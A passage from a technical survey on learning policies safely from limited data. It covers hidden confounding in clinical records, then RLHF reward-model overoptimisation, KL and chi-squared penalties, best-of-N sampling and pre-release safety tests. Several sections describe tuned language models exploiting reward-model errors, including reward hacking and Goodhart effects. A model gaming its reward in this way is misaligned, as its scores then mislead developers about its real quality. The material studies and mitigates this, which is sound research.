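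Hidden confounding can also make sparse data more dangerous. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises the concern of Jeter and colleagues that, for the sickest patients, the usual treatments have consistently low rewards, while rarer ones can have high but noisy estimates. A smaller chance error is then enough to make a rare treatment look best. A count threshold helps with the rare treatment, but it does not correct the estimate for the usual one, which confounding has biased downwards.

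### Limiting the effect of what the chart omits

Records alone cannot show how much hidden confounding there is, so Kallus and Zhou (*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, 2018) ask the user to set a limit, Γ. The method assumes that, among patients with the same chart, those who would have a particular outcome under a treatment had odds of receiving it within a factor of Γ of the odds for the whole group. Setting Γ = 1 assumes no hidden confounding.

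If patients with a given chart received a treatment with probability e, the ordinary importance weight for those who got it is 1/e. Under the assumption, each patient's correct weight lies between

1 + (1/e − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/e − 1).

For each candidate policy, the method finds the weights within these limits that minimise the candidate's estimated gain over the existing policy. It then chooses the candidate with the largest worst-case gain, as in robust baseline regret, or keeps the existing policy if no worst-case gain is positive.

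Suppose the existing policy is a guideline to give the drug to all 10,000 patients in the table above, and the candidate policy is to give it to none of them.

| Γ | Lowest survival without drug | Highest survival with drug | Worst-case change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6% | 60.6% | +26.0 |
| 1.5 | 82.1% | 71.1% | +11.0 |
| 2 | 78.2% | 77.4% | +0.8 |
| 3 | 71.6% | 84.4% | −12.8 |
| True values | 70.0% | 78.4% | −8.4 |

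The method keeps the guideline when Γ is above about 2.05. But a hospital that chose 1.5 would switch, expecting to gain at least 11 points, and would lose 8.4. The true factor in this example is about 4.5, which cannot be determined from the records. One way to choose Γ is to see how much the odds of treatment change when a recorded variable such as age is left out. People who know how the clinicians work must then judge whether anything missing from the chart could matter more.

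Kallus and Zhou prove that, if Γ is large enough, the learned policy does no worse than the existing one, apart from a sampling error that shrinks with more data. The proof also requires every patient to have at least some minimum probability of getting each treatment, even given factors missing from the chart, so it doesn't cover treatments that clinicians never gave. It applies to one decision per patient, and the existing policy must be a rule that uses only the chart, such as a guideline. If clinicians' own judgement is better than the guideline, the learned policy could improve on the guideline and still be worse than the clinicians.

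Studies of hormone replacement therapy show how large hidden confounding can be. In an observational study, women who took it had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the parallel randomised trial, the treated group had so much more of the disease that the investigators stopped it early, and prescriptions later fell by 80%. Kallus and Zhou used the two studies to build a partly simulated test. They trained policies on the observational data and evaluated them on the trial data. Policies from ordinary methods caused harm, while those from the robust method could improve on the baseline.

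Later work has refined the approach. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives tighter bounds, and in simulations its estimator was the only one that still performed well as confounding grew. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that under hidden confounding, too, the policy with the best worst-case outcome can differ from the one with the best worst-case gain. Both methods still require the user to assume a limit on the strength of the hidden confounding.

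### Learning from a rule that never varies

Some organisations follow a fixed rule based entirely on recorded facts. There is then no hidden confounding, because nothing unrecorded affects the choice of action. But people with the same record always get the same action, so every alternative has a count of zero. Importance weighting therefore cannot evaluate a different rule, and SPIBB would return the existing rule.

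Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, studied this problem using a risk score that helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide whether to release people awaiting trial. The score adds up points for age, current charges and criminal history, and flags anyone with four or more points as at elevated risk of committing a violent crime.

Their method keeps the recorded outcomes wherever a new rule agrees with the old one. Where the rules differ, it relies on an assumption about how outcomes vary between similar people, and uses the worst outcome consistent with that assumption. For example, suppose a hospital gives a drug only to patients at severity level 10 or above, and 70% of those at level 10 survive. If survival with the drug changes by at most one percentage point per level, at least 68% of patients at level 8 and 65% at level 5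 would survive with the drug. If 66% of untreated patients survive at level 8 and 72% at level 5, the method extends the drug to level 8 but not to level 5.

In a similar example in the paper, an action helps everyone, but the existing rule gives it only from level 10 upwards. The method extends the action down to level 4, which improves the average outcome by 2.5%, where the largest possible improvement is 4.2%. That calculation uses the correct limit on how fast outcomes change. An analyst with real data can check the limit among people who received the action, but has to assume that it also holds for those who didn't.

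If the assumption is right and the data are unlimited, the new rule cannot be worse than the old one. With a finite sample, the method only limits the probability that it is worse.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 court cases from an experiment that randomly varied whether the judge saw the risk score. When they set a low enough penalty for violent crime, the method flagged fewer people. When the penalty was high, it kept the existing rule. The method also left the bail recommendations unchanged because the data were too noisy. The experiment tested the effect of showing the score, so the effects of the new rules are only estimates.

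### Recent studies and trials

Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, estimated from medical records that policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best overall, which supports the criticism of four-hour steps. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) measured outcomes under the learned policies in a simulator. Forcing irregular decisions into fixed time steps produced policies that adapted poorly to unpredictable timing. The usual retrospective evaluation missed this problem when it used data divided in the same way.

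*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) argues that standard measures, including fitted Q evaluation, assess only how well a policy imitates recorded behaviour and cannot detect when that imitation is harmful.

The most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), concerns the single decision of when to add vasopressin for patients in septic shock who are already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. The researchers learned a rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and evaluated it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The rule would start vasopressin in 87% of patients, compared with 31% in practice, and would do so when the norepinephrine dose was lower.

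Treatment that agreed with the rule was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). But clinicians were not using the rule, so its benefit is an estimate from records. The records also had limited coverage of the rule's exact timing. Among 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians gave it, only 14% started it in the recommended hour.

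Kalimouttou and colleagues addressed hidden confounding with an E-value of 1.46. This means a hidden factor could explain the whole result if it were linked to a 1.46-fold difference in both the chance of treatment that followed the rule and the risk of death. By the same formula, differences of about 1.27-fold in both would be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect. These are modest differences for intensive care, and the study's data left out the source of infection and how soon doctors controlled it.

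The direction of the bias is uncertain. If clinicians save vasopressin for patients who look worst, the estimated benefit would be too low. If more attentive teams start it earlier, some of the apparent benefit would come from better care. The result also depended on modelling choices. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval that included 1, and the association was not statistically significant when the model used two-hour steps or when the parts of the reward were weighted equally.

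Earlier randomised trials give some reason for caution. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, cites a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04) for vasopressin and similar drugs, and considers the benefit in the 2025 study larger than expected. But those trials did not test the learned rule, and better timing might matter. A review, *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, finds some support for starting earlier but calls the best timing uncertain.

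Researchers have run randomised trials of reinforcement learning in settings where mistakes do less harm. For example, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial that measured outcomes while people used a program to encourage physical activity.

The closest test for vasopressin is a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*. Each hospital alternates between two strategies, adding vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. The trial compares deaths within 28 days. Because the strategy depends on the hospital and the date rather than on how ill a patient looks, hidden differences in severity should not bias the comparison. If the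 lower threshold saves lives, that would support the learned rule's general preference for starting earlier, but not its recommendations for individual patients.

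## Language models tuned on limited preference data

Developers train a language model on a large body of text, then usually tune it towards responses that people prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, then tune the language model to produce responses with high predicted rewards.

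In the terms used so far, a prompt is a state and a complete response is an action. The model before tuning, called the reference model or π_ref, serves as the behaviour policy. Each prompt leads to a single decision, so errors can't spread through later values as they do in fitted-Q. But there are so many possible responses that almost all have a count of zero, which makes a count threshold useless. The quality of the tuned policy therefore depends on how well the reward model generalises from the responses that people compared.

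According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), even well-resourced projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgements. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the comparisons come from one distribution of responses and tuning creates another. Styles and loopholes that were rare in the data can therefore become common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

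Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response y to response y′ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3% of the time. Comparisons therefore give information only about differences between rewards, and they give poor estimates of large differences.

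### Where the correspondence breaks down

Developers have two advantages over a hospital. They can compute the exact probability of any response under the reference model and sample new responses from it without putting anyone at risk.

However, the compared responses may have come from a model other than the reference model. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the model that produced the comparison data gave response B 0.1% of the time, while the reference model gives it half the time. A tuned model that always gives B has only doubled B's probability, so it is still close to the reference model, but the reward model was trained on hardly any examples of B. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) therefore bounds the error using the distance from the reward model's training data. The calculations below assume that the reference model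 produced the compared responses.

### What a small KL divergence permits

The usual objective in RLHF is to maximise

E[ r̂(x, y) ] − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y is the tuned model's response, r̂ is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the tuned model's responses. It is the logarithmic penalty that Jiang and Xie call a very weak restraint.

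Suppose now that the reference model gives response A 99.9% of the time and B 0.1%. A sample of 1,000 responses contains about one B. The table shows how far the tuned model moves from the reference model as it gives B more often. The last column is the chi-squared divergence, the distance that CQL penalises.

| Tuned model's probability of B | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
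| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 249 |
| 100% | 6.9 | 999 |

A policy that gives B a hundred times as often as the reference model has a KL divergence from it of only 0.37. If B were a thousand times rarer under the reference model, a policy that still gave it 10% of the time would have a KL divergence of only 1.06, but a chi-squared divergence of about 10,000.

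Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain why the second measure is more useful. It limits how much the reward model's error can grow when the responses change:

average error under π ≤ √( (1 + chi-squared divergence) × mean squared error under π_ref ).

For example, suppose the reward model is right about A and overrates B by 1. Its mean squared error on the reference model's responses is 0.001, so it looks accurate. On responses from a tuned model that gives B half the time, the reward model's average error is 0.5, almost exactly the maximum the formula allows.

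The two penalties lead to very different policies. Suppose B appears better than A by 1, and λ = 0.1. Under the KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to π_ref × e^(r̂/λ), which multiplies the odds of B by about 22,000 and gives B 95.7% of the time. Under the chi-squared penalty, the best policy gives B 0.6% of the time.

### Whether a stronger KL penalty is enough

A larger λ would also hold B down, but it would limit well-supported improvements too. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with an example of four responses. In one version, the reference model gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time, and a bad one, worth 0, nearly all the rest of the time. The other two responses have a probability of 0.05% each. One is worth 1 and the other 0, but the reward model ranks them the wrong way round. This can easily happen, because 1,000 comparisons have a 14% chance of including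 neither.

The reference model's expected reward is 0.25. The table gives the true expected reward after tuning.

| λ | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

A well-chosen KL penalty works nearly as well here, but one that is somewhat too weak produces a model much worse than the reference model. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to prove that sometimes no strength of KL penalty works well.

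The paper's method, χPO, combines both penalties. It changes one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes a model on preference comparisons without training a separate reward model. The guarantee for χPO has the same form as those for other pessimistic methods, but the bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the rewards. With R = 5, the bound falls below 1 only with more than 485 million comparisons, so it is of little use for real datasets.

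Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarising posts with a model of one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often its summaries beat a baseline.

| λ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, which is the standard setting for DPO, the difference is well within the margin of error. Comparing the methods at the same λ also favours χPO, because its second penalty makes the total penalty stronger. The experiment therefore supports using χPO to protect against a badly chosen λ or too much training, rather than to get a better model from a well-tuned run. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) also reports smaller shortfalls with the combined penalty than with KL alone.

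### Optimisation first helps and then harms

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how tuning goes wrong. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised language models against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold one.

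The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. When they sampled n responses and kept the one with the highest score, the gain followed

d × (a − b × d), where d = √KL,

and a and b depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the reference model's level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods such as DPO.

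Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. The penalty acted like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the settings. They also note that a small, well-targeted change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

If a KL penalty is mainly a way to stop in time, developers need to know when to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from the number of comparisons, M, and the permitted KL divergence, K. In their model, the average gain in true reward is at most

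σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where σ is the spread of the true rewards and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Ten times as many comparisons therefore support about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models built on Qwen3 models. The best gain grew roughly with √(ln M), and this curve accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to ln M fitted almost as well. The researchers found the best stopping point for each dataset using the gold scores, which real developers don't have. They also selected or reweighted existing responses rather than tuning a model.

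A KL limit is adequate protection in the theory but not in the two-response example, because their reward models differ. The proof that the limit is nearly achievable scores each response by its expected reward given the comparisons, so a response that nobody compared gets an average score and the optimiser does not favour it. This is the Bayesian argument with a correct prior. A KL limit is much less safe when the reward model overrates unfamiliar responses.

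In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that it also matters how rare very large errors are. If they are rare enough (a "light-tailed" distribution), relaxing the KL penalty can lead to arbitrarily high true reward. If large errors are more common ("heavy-tailed"), a policy can get an arbitrarily high score while being no better than the reference model. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they expect that future sources of reward may not be.

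### Picking the best of many samples

Developers can also use best-of-N sampling, which leaves the reference model unchanged, samples N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. This can't make any response more than N times as likely as it was under the reference model, so N limits how far the policy moves from the data.

Suppose the reward model greatly overrates a bad response that the reference model gives once in 1,000 samples. The chance that this response is among the N candidates is 1% with N = 10, 63% with N = 1,000, and almost 100% with N = 8,192.

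Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a limit on the useful number of samples. For rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall relative to a good comparison policy is, apart from constants and logarithms, at most

C/N + ε × √N,

where ε is the reward model's typical error on the reference model's responses, and C is one plus the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. The first term falls as N grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises because it is also more likely to contain an overrated one.

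With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.20 at N = 100, 0.33 at N = 1,000 and 1.0 at N = 10,000. The best N grows in proportion to (C/ε)^(2/3). It is larger when the reference model rarely gives good responses, because finding one takes more samples, and smaller when the reward model is less accurate.

The pessimistic version sets its level of caution independently of the number of samples. It computes a threshold from the scores of N responses, then accepts each response with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. This approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. The bound becomes ε√C, or about 0.03 in the example, and doesn't get worse as N grows.

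The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on school mathematics problems, relative to the reference model, Phi-3-Mini, with N = 8,192.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimistic version |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N did worse than the reference model. Pessimism prevented this loss, but a better reward model helped much more. The comparison favours the pessimistic version because Huang and colleagues tuned its penalty but kept N fixed for best-of-N. Many of the differences on other tasks were not statistically significant.

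*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), which shares an author, Adam Block, with the previous paper, defends best-of-N. It measures success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen response beats one from the reference model. By that measure, best-of-N is optimal if N is well chosen, while the chi-squared version can do arbitrarily worse than a new variant proposed in the paper. Too large an N still does harm, which the new variant is meant to prevent. The better method therefore depends partly on whether the size of an improvement matters or only how often one occurs.

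Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) consider the chi-squared version too conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike. They train a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal features, then subtract the network's prediction error from the reward score. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the responses, and OASST was the reward model. The figures give accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

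| Selection by | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on the school problems. But choosing the most typical response, without using the reward model's score, did nearly as well there and better on the other two tasks. Much of the benefit came from staying near familiar behaviour rather than from the reward, as with the survival instinct in simulated robots.

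### Testing a tuned model before using it

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, adapt the accept-or-keep test to language models. They train one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. They tune the language model for helpfulness under a deliberately strict limit on harm, then run it on held-out prompts. The method returns the tuned model if the upper confidence bound on its average cost, from a t-test, is below the limit, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

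This test avoids the high variance of importance weighting because the developers can generate the tuned model's responses instead of reweighting old ones. But the cost model has to score those responses, and its scores may be wrong for any that are unlike its training data. Testing on more held-out prompts cannot correct that error. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts will resemble those in the test.

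Another problem with the limit on harm is that comparisons determine only differences between costs, so a cost of zero has no fixed meaning unless something else defines it. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, used extra training terms to push the costs of harmful and harmless responses apart, but Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out.

In 30 runs with an allowed error rate of 10%, the procedure never returned a model that the cost model rated unsafe. Thirty runs without an error are consistent with a true error rate as high as 9.5%. Every candidate passed the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

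Developers could instead ask people to compare the tuned model's responses with the reference model's on new prompts. If people prefer the tuned model 55% of the time, about 620 comparisons give an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that they prefer it more than half the time. But if the tuned model responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000, those 620 comparisons would more often than not include no harmful response. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a harmful response.

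*StepCOPS* (2026) certifies a floor for the lower tail of a tuned model's scores. The certificate remains valid when developers choose among several candidates, and the method issues none when there is too little data. The certificate covers only automatic judges' scores, so it can't establish that people would find the responses safe.

### Fresh comparisons and poor reference models

Collecting new comparisons from the tuned model is a more direct remedy for low coverage. In the two-response example, B appears about 0.2 times on average in 200 responses from the reference model, but about 20 times in 200 responses from a tuned model that gives B 10% of the time. That is enough to reveal that the reward model greatly overrates B. Developers can collect these comparisons before release, so only the people paid to judge the responses see the bad ones. Huang and colleagues (2024) accept that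 fresh feedback reduces over-optimisation, but call it costly and impractical in many settings.

Without new comparisons, the case for keeping the reference model is strongest when the reward model is poor. In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and optimising against them improved the policy little.

The main objection to keeping the reference model is that it may be unsafe. A hospital's behaviour policy comes from trained clinicians, but a reference model is often an intermediate version that nobody meant to release. Chittepu and colleagues treat a result of "No Solution Found" as safe by definition and leave the developer to decide what to use instead, which may be the base model. Falling back on the starting model would have been a poor way to avoid harm in their experiment, because GPT-4 judged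 the tuned model's responses less harmful than the starting model's on 85 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 7.

The reference model can also change during tuning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a KL penalty with periodic resets of the reference model, which did slightly better than the paper's own method when the reward model was strongest. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) used the reference model to calibrate the reward, which reduced reward hacking even without a KL penalty.

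The model that anchors the penalty and the model to fall back on can be different. The anchor should be close to whatever produced the compared responses, because the reward model is most accurate on responses like those. The fallback should be a model whose behaviour the developers have already found acceptable, such as the version now in use.
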